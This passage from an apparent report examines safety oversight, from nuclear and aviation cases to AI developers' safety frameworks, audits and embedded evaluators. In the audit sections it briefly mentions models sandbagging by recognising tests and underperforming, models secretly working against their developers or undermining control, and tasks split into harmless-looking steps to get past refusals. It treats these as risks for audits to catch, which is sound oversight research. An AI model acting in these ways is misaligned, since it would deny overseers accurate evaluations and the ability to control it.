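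The NRC knew about the leaks too, and had accepted the industry's reassurances without verifying several key assumptions. But the workers found the hole because the NRC had asked for nozzle inspections. The company wanted to delay these until its next planned shutdown in spring 2002, and the NRC began preparing an order to close the plant by the end of 2001. They settled on a shutdown date of 16 February. A regulator with no power to close the plant would have had less leverage, although it is uncomfortable that the NRC agreed to the extra weeks.

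INPO later sent the industry a confidential report that blamed the damage on putting production ahead of safety and warned that other plants might have the same problem. The public learned about the report only because somebody leaked it to the *New York Times*, according to Ideastream Public Media (2002). Confidentiality helps INPO get candid answers, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to judge how well its reviews work.

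The plant's owner paid $28 million under a settlement with the Justice Department, and the NRC continued extra inspections until 2009. The task force made 51 recommendations for the NRC itself, and senior managers accepted all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*.

### Whether the adviser should also be the enforcer

People are more willing to admit mistakes to somebody who cannot punish them. The FAA set up a reporting programme for pilots and air traffic controllers in 1975, but many were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA has handled the reports since 1976 and removes the names before sharing them. NASA can warn the FAA about a confusing runway sign but cannot order anybody to replace it.

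Two other arguments support keeping advice separate from enforcement. An inspector who recommended a procedure may be reluctant to condemn it later. Companies may also follow an inspector's suggestions without thinking, because they are afraid to refuse.

The main argument for combining the two roles is that managers can ignore advice. BP's managers at Texas City had plenty of warnings, and INPO's criticism changed little at Peach Bottom until the NRC stepped in. If the roles are separate, each body may also assume that the other is dealing with a problem. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, set up after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963, shows that the roles can coexist. Its safety authority enforces the rules, but the Navy treats audits as a chance to learn. The managers responsible for cost and schedule can choose only from designs that a separate technical authority has approved. According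 to the National Commission, the Navy lost a submarine to noncombat causes about every three years between 1915 and 1963, but has lost none certified under SUBSAFE.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a site has 100 serious faults. Staff tell confidential reviewers about 80 of them, and the company fixes half of those, so 40 get fixed. Staff tell inspectors about only 40, but the inspectors can force the company to fix 95% of them, so 38 get fixed. Now suppose the reviewers tell the regulator about any fault the company hasn't fixed by a deadline, and this also raises the share fixed to 95%. More faults then get fixed than under full confidentiality, as long as staff still disclose more than 42. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much less staff would disclose if they knew the regulator might hear about it.

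Reviewers can limit that loss by reporting the fault without naming the person who mentioned it. The regulator needs to know that nobody has tested a switch since March, but usually not which technician said so. Leaving out the name will not protect the source if only one technician tests switches.

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that regulators should start with persuasion and move to harsher penalties only if it fails. EASA's rule for organisations that keep ignoring warning signs is similar. After Deepwater Horizon, the National Commission considered a body like the nuclear industry's INPO for the oil industry, which might send its evaluations to insurers and regulators, according to Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010). That would give the evaluations more force, but probably make oil workers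 more guarded than their nuclear counterparts.

### Staff who report without waiting for an audit

Employees see the plant all year, so giving them a safe way to report concerns provides an evaluator with evidence that does not depend on an audit visit. American law protects nuclear workers from retaliation for raising safety concerns, and Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 gives similar protection to workers in most industries. But these laws mostly compensate people after an employer has punished them, so they may do little to reassure somebody deciding whether to speak up.

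Davis-Besse had an ombudsman to whom staff could take concerns. Someone raised the incomplete cleaning of the lid in 2000, but the NRC's task force found no record that the ombudsman had processed the concern. In 1998, a worker had complained that he had no respirator while repairing a fan on an air cooler and might breathe in boric acid dust. The company's investigators confirmed that there was boric acid on the cooler, which was evidence of a leak, but they treated the complaint only as a health matter and did not find out where the acid came from.

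An evaluator can trace a few old concerns through to the equipment, as with any other hazard report, and ask what happened to the people who raised them. If several have since left or lost promotions, other staff will have noticed. The evaluator can also compare how many concerns staff raised internally with how many they took straight to the regulator. If the company receives few and the regulator receives many, staff probably do not trust the internal channel.

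A lack of reports is weak evidence of safety. Suppose 20 people know about a fault and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If fear of retaliation cuts each person's chance to 1%, the chance of at least one report falls to 18%. In practice it may be lower still, because people who know that their colleagues have seen the same fault may assume that somebody else has reported it.

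Reports can also be mistaken or part of a personal dispute. An evaluator can still use them without deciding whether the person who made them is trustworthy, because a good report usually names a piece of equipment or a date that the evaluator can check. At Davis-Besse, anyone who took the concern about the lid seriously could have checked it against the plant's own videotape.

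## What AI developers' published safety frameworks can show

A frontier AI developer builds general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Outsiders can rarely interview a developer's staff or test its controls, so they usually start their evaluation with its safety framework, the company's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, developers promised to publish these frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that twelve companies had done so and six had not. Some laws now require publication too.

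### What a framework contains

In a typical framework, the company picks two to four kinds of severe risk, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. For each, it sets a capability threshold, which describes what a model would have to be able to do to become dangerous. It then runs model evaluations to test whether a model has reached the threshold. If the model has, the company needs certain safeguards, such as filters that block harmful answers or security to stop anyone stealing the model. Decision rules cover who approves a release and what happens if the safeguards are not ready.

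One of OpenAI's thresholds concerns models that speed up AI research. A model reaches it if, for several months, the company can make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Few thresholds are this precise. Most companies use phrases like "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". They are even vaguer about safeguards, and none commits to a measurable standard such as blocking 99% of harmful requests.

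These parts correspond roughly to the four components of an SMS. The gaps in the last column come from Stelling and colleagues.

| SMS component | Matching parts of a framework | Often thin or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy and objectives | Who decides; how much risk the company accepts | A senior risk officer; any limit on the probability of severe harm |
| Safety risk management | Kinds of risk, thresholds, evaluations, safeguards | A way to find new kinds of risk; measures against losing control of a model |
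| Safety assurance | Repeat evaluations, checks on safeguards, audits, rules for updating the framework | Internal audit; checks that safeguards still work |
| Safety promotion | Training, drills, ways for staff to raise concerns | Making risk part of engineers' daily work |

No company scored above 10% on its process for discovering kinds of risk it had not already named. This gap is especially serious because an SMS depends on identifying hazards, and these companies mostly work from a fixed list.

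The frameworks are also weak on management of change. A developer can make a model more capable without training a new one, for example by connecting it to better tools, so an old evaluation may no longer apply. Anthropic and Microsoft take such improvements into account to some extent, but seven of the 12 companies barely mention them, if at all.

### SaferAI's study of 12 frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, scored each framework against 65 criteria. The criteria are based on a proposal that adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They form four equally weighted groups, and within each group the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they thought mattered most.

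A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention, 10% for a bare mention, 25% for limited information and 50% for a structured approach with important gaps. The higher scores are 75%, 90% and 100%. A company that writes "we may consider" an action gets less credit than one that writes "we will". One researcher scored three of the groups and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all 780 scores.

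| Group of criteria | Median | Best company | Every company's best practice combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

Cohere had the lowest overall score, at 8%. These scores are very low, but the researchers deliberately chose a demanding benchmark, drawn from industries that have had decades to develop their practices.

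The last column uses the highest score that any company achieved on each criterion. A company that adopted all the practices behind these scores would score 54%, triple the median. This is good evidence that companies could promise much more, since at least one competitor has already made each promise. It is weaker evidence that they could keep all the promises, because the study did not check whether any company had kept its own.

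The 54% is also probably a little too high, because the best of 12 scores is likely to be generous. Suppose all 12 companies deserve 50% on a criterion, but the graders are equally likely to give 25%, 50% or 75%. There would then be a more than 99% chance that at least one company gets 75%. The real errors should be smaller, since the researchers discussed the scores until few disagreements remained. But this also means nobody knows how closely independent assessors would agree.

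Seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored 0% for internal audit. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, because its framework is subject to the company's independent internal audit. However, it is unclear whether the auditors would examine AI risks or only check procedures.

External audits were more common. G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, scored 90% for promising annual outside audits of its compliance. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. Anthropic scored 75% for outside reviews about once a year, which it limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". OpenAI scored 50% because it promised outside checks of security and safeguards but not of whether it follows the framework. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

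### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) draws on a wider range of evidence. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, compared nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks. Its staff collected company documents, news reports, incident records and results from independent tests of the models, up to 3 June 2026. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, which five answered.

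Seven outside experts then each graded the companies in the areas they knew best. They chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

Small changes in these grades mean little. OpenAI dropped from a C+ in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) to a C, but its score fell only from 2.31 to 2.28. Some of the indicators are also only loosely related to how well a company controls risk, such as whether it answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe.

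Anthropic received a B- for safety frameworks and OpenAI a C+. The institute's own experts did the grading, but the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of SaferAI's evidence in this area. Both evaluations put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top, but because of this overlap, their agreement is not independent confirmation.

The wider evidence is most useful where it contradicts a company's policy. Meta's whistleblowing policy, for instance, was reasonably good, but the experts marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other cases. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders had finished testing a model only after "some period of broad internal use", which readers could not have learned from its framework.

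Still, much of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Its experts could not check a claim that a reporting system works by asking to see the database, as an aviation inspector can.

### How far reviews of published documents can reach

Reviewers can usually tell whether a framework covers an item, although they may set very different standards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists nine of the 12 frameworks as covering how often the company will evaluate its models. But Stelling and colleagues scored seven of the 12 at 10% or less on this. At least four frameworks must therefore mention the subject without committing the company to much.

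Reviewers can also judge part of suitability, such as whether a framework leaves out an obvious risk or sets a threshold too vague to apply. The 2025 version of Anthropic's framework that SaferAI scored described what safeguards had to achieve at the third safety level but not at the fourth. Whether this made the framework unsuitable depended on how close Anthropic's unreleased models were to the fourth level, which outsiders did not know. Stelling and colleagues warn that a company could score well for having a threshold even if the threshold was too high to catch a dangerous model in time.

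A published framework cannot show whether a company follows the processes it describes or whether they work. In a week, a company could copy the best clause on each subject from its competitors and get the highest score in SaferAI's study without changing how it trains or releases models. Another company might test every model thoroughly and regularly delay releases, but score close to zero because it published only two vague pages.

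Both problems have occurred. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without the usual report on its testing. Anthropic had described open-ended testing for unknown risks in a 2022 research paper, but SaferAI did not credit this because it was not in the framework and Anthropic might have stopped doing it. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025), which summarises an international scientific report on AI safety, notes that implementation of the frameworks can be mixed.

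Stelling and colleagues argue that a low score is still a legitimate criticism, because companies should document these practices publicly. That is fair as a criticism of how well the public can hold a company to account, but a lower score does not necessarily mean that a company is more dangerous. SaferAI scored Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, at 21% to 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also counts factors such as safety research, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

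### When the commitment itself changes

A company can also comply with its framework by changing it. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, with a substantially rewritten version 3.0. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic had committed to pause training more capable models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

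Anthropic's main reason was that if a careful developer stops alone, developers with weaker safeguards may move ahead. The old policy already contained a milder form of this argument. Anthropic might lower its requirements if a competitor had equally dangerous models without equivalent safeguards, because it would then add little to the overall risk. The company has since supported the option of a pause, but only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stop together and can verify that the others have stopped.

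The rewrite also introduced regular risk reports and published plans for safety work. The Future of Life Institute's experts gave Anthropic credit for having outsiders review the reports. Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B- between the two editions of the Index, even though several experts harshly criticized the weaker pledge. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The computer scientist Stuart Russell, a member of the panel, said that companies were now planning to release systems even when doing so was demonstrably unsafe.

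The experts found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their commitments to pause. They worried that if each company's obligations depend on what its competitors do, they could all lower their standards together. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes more broadly that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a lasting replacement.

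A conditional pledge gives outsiders much less to rely on, though Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would achieve little. A reviewer could check the old commitment by finding out whether the safeguards were ready and whether training had stopped, but checking the new one also requires knowing how far ahead Anthropic is, which depends on competitors' unreleased models. If Anthropic trained a model without adequate safeguards because a rival was close behind, an auditor who checked only compliance with the current policy might find nothing wrong.

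A reviewer should therefore keep every version of a framework, compare them clause by clause and ask the company to explain each commitment that has become weaker. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot easily tell sensible revision from backsliding without a log of changes and the reasons for them. Some revision is necessary because companies wrote the early thresholds before they knew much about the models those thresholds would apply to.

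The timing of a change to a framework can help show whether the system works in practice or only on paper. xAI published a draft framework with specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds in tests of its cyber capabilities, and in August it removed the thresholds from the final version. This doesn't prove that xAI removed them because of Grok 4, but a reviewer should ask whether it did, and could also ask for the management-of-change assessment, if xAI made one.

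### Safety cases and "paper safety"

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer in their frameworks to safety cases, which are like those for offshore platforms but cover an AI model. Researchers have sketched several, including one meant to show that a model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, warn that these documents could become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise used to rubber-stamp a decision. They criticize most proposals for concentrating on the decision to release a finished model. In older industries, engineers develop the safety case alongside the system and keep updating it until the system is retired. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of careful decisions throughout its design, not because the aircraft didn't crash during testing.

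Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has criticized safety cases more generally. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks that they harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. For a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, the developer would first consider whether to change the training to limit what the model learns about the subject, then record its decision and the results of later tests.

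This reply deals well with the problem of timing, but less well with the pressure to reach a particular answer. The people writing a safety case usually work for a company that wants to release the model, and starting early doesn't change that. The Nimrod safety case took years to prepare and still had large gaps. Some AI researchers have suggested that reviewers also read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence, among others, considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. Even if both points are right, a reviewer might still learn something from reading the opposing argument.

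An outsider who reads a framework can see only that the company has promised a safety case. An evaluator with access to the company could find out when staff started writing the safety case and whether it led them to change the training, add a safeguard or delay a release. If staff started a week before launch and changed nothing, the safety case was probably paper safety.

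## Audits inside AI developers and the laws that require them

Someone has to look inside an AI developer to learn whether it follows its safety framework. What they learn depends on how long they stay, which records they can read and whom they can question. An engineer who tests one model for three weeks and a team that reads internal messages for three years could both call their work an audit, but the team's conclusions would deserve much more trust.

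Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed a scale for describing that difference. Its contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which test AI models and would probably get work from the audits the paper recommends.

### Four levels of assurance

The scale has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level adds to the access that auditors have at the level below.

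| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; an organisation chart; the company's written statements | Tests for dangerous capabilities; some attempts to get round safeguards; document review | Possible now, with early pilots done |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Part of the models' inner workings; samples of training logs; decision records; incident information; staff in several departments | Repeating some of the company's evaluations; harder attacks on safeguards; comparing practice with policy | Early to mid-2026 |
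| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full; any process or decision; internal messages about safety | Continuous automated monitoring; review of major decisions as managers make them | Perhaps early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all computing equipment; facilities and staff at short notice | Hardware checks; unannounced inspections; several independent teams; rewards for whistleblowers | Perhaps late 2027, with heavy investment |

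Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimate very roughly that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. These are small sums for companies with billions in revenue, so the main constraints are probably the supply of skilled auditors and the companies' willingness to give them access.

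An AAL-1 auditor can learn a lot about a model but little about the company. The paper's example of a conclusion at this level is that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. This is direct evidence, like pressing the emergency stop button at Buncefield, although a more skilled tester might still have found something. The auditor mostly has to trust what staff write about how the company makes decisions. An AAL-1 audit can therefore expose a policy that the company's documents plainly contradict, but it cannot detect a gap between those documents and what people do.

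At AAL-2, auditors begin to test whether the framework is operating. They read release checklists, decision records and logs of problems that staff escalated to senior managers. They repeat a sample of the company's evaluations to see whether staff ran them as described. They interview people in the safety, security, policy and product teams about how the company makes decisions in practice, and compare the answers with the policy.

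Suppose a framework says that a safety committee must see the evaluation results before approving a release. An auditor checks the latest release, dated 12 March, and finds minutes from 10 March in which the committee approved it. The evaluation log shows that the last test finished on 14 March, so the committee approved the release without all the results. The auditor could not have learned this from the framework alone. The auditor can then ask the engineer who ran the last test whether anyone was waiting for the result.

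An auditor who repeats only a sample of a company's evaluations can miss the faulty ones, just as an auditor who samples test records at a fuel depot can miss faulty tests. If one in ten of the company's evaluations was badly run, an auditor who repeats five at random has a 59% chance of finding nothing wrong. AAL-2 auditors also assume that the company is not deliberately deceiving them, so they could miss an undisclosed training run. AAL-3 auditors would look for one by accounting for the company's use of computing power. AAL-4 is for cases such as a safety agreement between the United States and China, where the audit must catch even a determined cheat.

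A reader of an audit report needs to know both its AAL and which of the four stages of the aviation test its conclusions concern. The AAL measures only how confident the auditor can be in those conclusions, so the levels do not correspond to the stages. At AAL-3, an auditor could be almost certain that a company applies its capability threshold exactly as written, even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model.

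### How a correct finding can mislead

An auditor can be right about one model and still give readers a false picture of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means treating a part or a simplified version of something as enough to judge the whole. They describe four ways it can happen.

The simplest mistake is to audit only the best-controlled system. A developer has many systems at once, including unreleased research models, special versions for large customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor may correctly find that the public chatbot is well controlled while staff use a more capable model with fewer safeguards. KP3 inspectors would have made the same mistake if they had tested only the newest valve on each platform.

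After the audit, a company can also loosen a filter, connect a new tool or send some users' requests to a different model. The auditor's results then describe a system that the company no longer runs. AAL-2 auditors partly guard against this by developing a statistical signature for the model they tested and checking that the company has deployed that model.

Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together. A model that refuses a dangerous request in a single conversation may still help if a user, or a program that controls the model, splits the task into harmless-looking steps. Conversely, strong controls around a risky model may keep the danger low.

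The fourth error concerns security. A company can protect its public service well but still leave its training systems exposed. A thief who copies the model can then run it without any of the filters that the auditor tested.

Because of these errors, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its models, computing hardware and decision-making. They concede that this is hard to achieve. Auditors also cannot look at everything, so they still have to choose what to sample and say what the sample leaves out.

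Brundage and colleagues think that even a correct conclusion about a whole company could become misleading within days or weeks as its systems change. They propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each conclusion and withdraw it automatically when an important assumption stops being true. Auditors would review slow-moving matters, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year. A training run, a release or an incident would trigger an extra review, and software would continuously check for changes in the systems that customers use.

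Automatic expiry is stricter than SM ICG's approach, which lets each aviation authority decide which changes matter, and it gives the auditor less discretion to overlook an inconvenient change. But it works only if the auditor learns of the change, and at AAL-1 the auditor has usually left by then.

### An internal audit function

A developer could deal with both problems by employing its own auditors. An internal audit function checks a company's governance, risk management and controls, and reports to the board rather than to the managers whose work it examines. Listed companies and banks commonly have such a function, but most of the frameworks SaferAI studied do not mention it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) covers the main choices a developer would face.

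The first choice is whether to audit the model, the systems around it or the developer's governance. Model audits, which might test whether filters block harmful answers, give the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities. But they need scarce specialists, can delay a release and go out of date quickly as people find new ways around the filters. They also don't prevent anyone from stealing a copy of the model. Audits of the surrounding systems, such as access controls, monitoring and incident response, stay valid longer and mostly need ordinary IT and security skills. Governance audits, which cover questions such as who can stop a release, cost the least and stay valid the longest.

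A company with a small budget might therefore start with a governance audit, which could easily end up checking only documents. An auditor can confirm in an afternoon that a safety committee exists and has a written right of veto. To find out whether the committee could use its veto in practice, the auditor has to examine a release that the committee doubted, which requires some of the technical evidence that makes model audits expensive.

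Staffing involves a compromise between knowledge of the company and independence from it. A company can employ all its auditors, hire an outside firm, or appoint a chief audit executive who brings in specialists when needed. Gomez and colleagues favour the last option, partly because it lets the company restrict its most sensitive information to its own staff. But the outside specialists then depend on an employee for the evidence they would most want to check.

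Audits could be annual, twice-yearly, quarterly, continuous or triggered by an event. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major model releases come about every 110 days, so there would typically be about three releases between annual audits. Governance changes slowly enough for an annual audit to be useful, but filters and access rights change too quickly.

Finally, the company has to decide what information its auditors may see. Gomez and colleagues distinguish four kinds, which the last column of the table matches to the four stages.

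| Kind of information | Examples | Stages it mostly helps to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Governance frameworks, safety policies, organisation charts | Present |
| Procedural | Internal reports, system documentation, designs of controls | Present and suitable |
| Operational | Staff interviews, incident records, results of internal tests | Operating |
| Technical | Model evaluations, logs, monitoring systems, computer code | Operating and effective |

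The information that is safest to share is the least useful for telling whether a safety management system exists only on paper. Technical information gives better assurance, but each additional person who can see it increases the risk of a leak. Companies can reduce this risk by having auditors work on site on monitored computers, or by letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive records.

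### Reviews of procedure that leave out results

A review limited to procedure, like the ones Anthropic promised in its 2025 framework, costs less than a full audit and needs less access, but it leaves out most of the "suitable" and "effective" stages. Suppose a company must test whether each new model can help with biological weapons. The reviewer finds that staff ran the test on time, wrote the report and got it signed, and concludes that the company complied. The records would look the same even if the test was too easy to pass, if staff made little effort to draw out the model's knowledge, or if the model recognised the test and performed badly on purpose, which AI researchers call sandbagging.

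An audit that excludes results also does not show whether a company reduces its risks or only measures them. For example, a procedure might require managers to "consider" a bad test result before release, and they would comply even if they considered it briefly and released the model anyway.

Certificates have a similar limitation. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is an international standard for managing AI, and a certification body can audit a company against it in the two stages that ISO/IEC 17021-1 prescribes. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025. The auditor looks for evidence that people use the management system, so a certificate shows more than that the system is "present". But the company assesses its own risks and selects its controls, and the standard sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. The certificate also covers only the activities in its scope. A customer who relies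 on a certificate for a company's commercial products may learn nothing about the research models its staff use, which is an example of the abstraction error of auditing the most visible system.

Gomez and colleagues note that developers publish certificates like these, along with SOC 2 reports on data security. In December 2025, they found little evidence that any outside assurance covered a developer's governance as a whole or its compliance with its safety framework.

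### What outsiders had finished by December 2026

By then, METR had completed several reviews, mostly of arguments about risk rather than of compliance. The list on its website includes reviews of Anthropic's sabotage risk reports in October 2025 and March 2026. These reports assess whether a model might secretly work against the company. Brundage and colleagues count the October review among the first AAL-1 audits.

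In May 2026, METR reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with models automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on evidence that included five passages Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report afterwards. If the review leads Anthropic to rewrite its argument, it will have done more than confirm that the document exists, though the reviewers still depended heavily on what Anthropic told them.

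METR also tested working controls. One staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring and securing the AI agents it uses internally, and found several new vulnerabilities. This is the closest equivalent to testing a valve on an oil platform. A reviewer could not have found these vulnerabilities by checking that Anthropic had a monitoring policy, but the result applies only to the part of the system that METR attacked.

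A broader pilot ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The pilot assessed the risk that agents used inside the companies might act against their developers' intentions. METR stated that, except where the report said otherwise, the companies had not removed anything important to its conclusions. Without such a statement, readers of an edited report cannot judge how much the editing matters.

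The reviews provide evidence about particular models, arguments and controls, chosen with the companies' agreement. None of them is an outside audit of whether a company follows its whole framework.

### Embedded evaluators

After the security incidents of summer 2026, developers promised to let outsiders work inside their companies. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, published on 29 September, Apollo Research (2026) argued that the usual test of a finished model comes too late. A model may do harm during training or internal use, and much of the risk depends on the procedures around it, such as whether monitoring covers every use. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo hoped to become an embedded evaluator itself, but its point about timing is sound, because a test just before release cannot detect what a model did months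 earlier.

Anthropic made its commitment in September, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. The two companies have since moved at different speeds and on different terms.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that on 15 October the company began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early discussions with others. Its funding arrangements vary. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and the two companies already had a business partnership. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody who has other significant business with a developer should evaluate it.

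OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November. Each has a different task:

- Apollo will investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months.
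- METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

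Goodfire's task looks more like technical help than an audit. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares it to contract work. He welcomes the programme but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's staff will have access "not comparable" to an employee's. They will see a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and a selection of evaluations, transcripts and safety case documents. They may ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. They are not allowed to publish results about internal-only models, which outsiders have no other way to examine. OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs and provides a place to work, but does not otherwise pay it.

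Some of the other terms are strong for a voluntary arrangement. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI may ask Transluce to remove confidential information, but Transluce can tell readers if the removals affected its conclusions. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason.

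The restrictions on interviews matter most for judging whether a safety management system works in practice. Apollo's assessors can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) explains. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other people, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

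Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company some control over whether employees' accounts are published. This kind of evidence exposed problems at Boeing, where employees described practices that were not in the manuals.

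Employees may also be cautious because they fear being dismissed for talking to evaluators. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. They are hardly neutral, but an assessor does not need to settle why the researchers were dismissed. If staff believe that talking to evaluators is dangerous, interviews with them will be less informative.

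Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI has given METR a narrower task than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI itself acknowledged the difference in a footnote. The article also reports that METR and another non-profit had only six days on site to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. They had too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or overconfident. Longer visits should help, but a large developer will always produce more records than six people can read.

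On the Brundage scale, Apollo's pilot is closest to AAL-2, because it lasts months and combines internal records with interviews. Transluce's pilot has some AAL-2 access but is only as long as an AAL-1 audit. METR's work at Anthropic could go further than either if "employee-like" means what it appears to mean. The table separates finished work from the rest.

| Developer | Work | Status at the start of December 2026 |
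|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR's reviews of risk reports and three-week attack on monitoring | Completed |
| Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | METR's pilot on internal AI agents | Completed |
| Anthropic | METR team with employee-like access | Begun in October |
| OpenAI | Apollo, four months | Agreed; two reports promised |
| OpenAI | Transluce, six weeks | Due to begin in early December |
| OpenAI | METR, largest training run | Agreed for a first phase |
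| OpenAI | Transluce, fuller assessment | Intended for early 2027; details not settled |

### What the laws make somebody check

Most of the laws require a developer to have a framework and follow it, but few require an outsider to check whether it does.

The European Union's AI Act grants the strongest powers of inspection. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The European Commission can demand documents, appoint independent experts and ask for access to a model, including its source code. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers would allow an inspector to test all four stages, but the Commission chooses when to use them, so a developer could go years without the Commission examining its release decisions.

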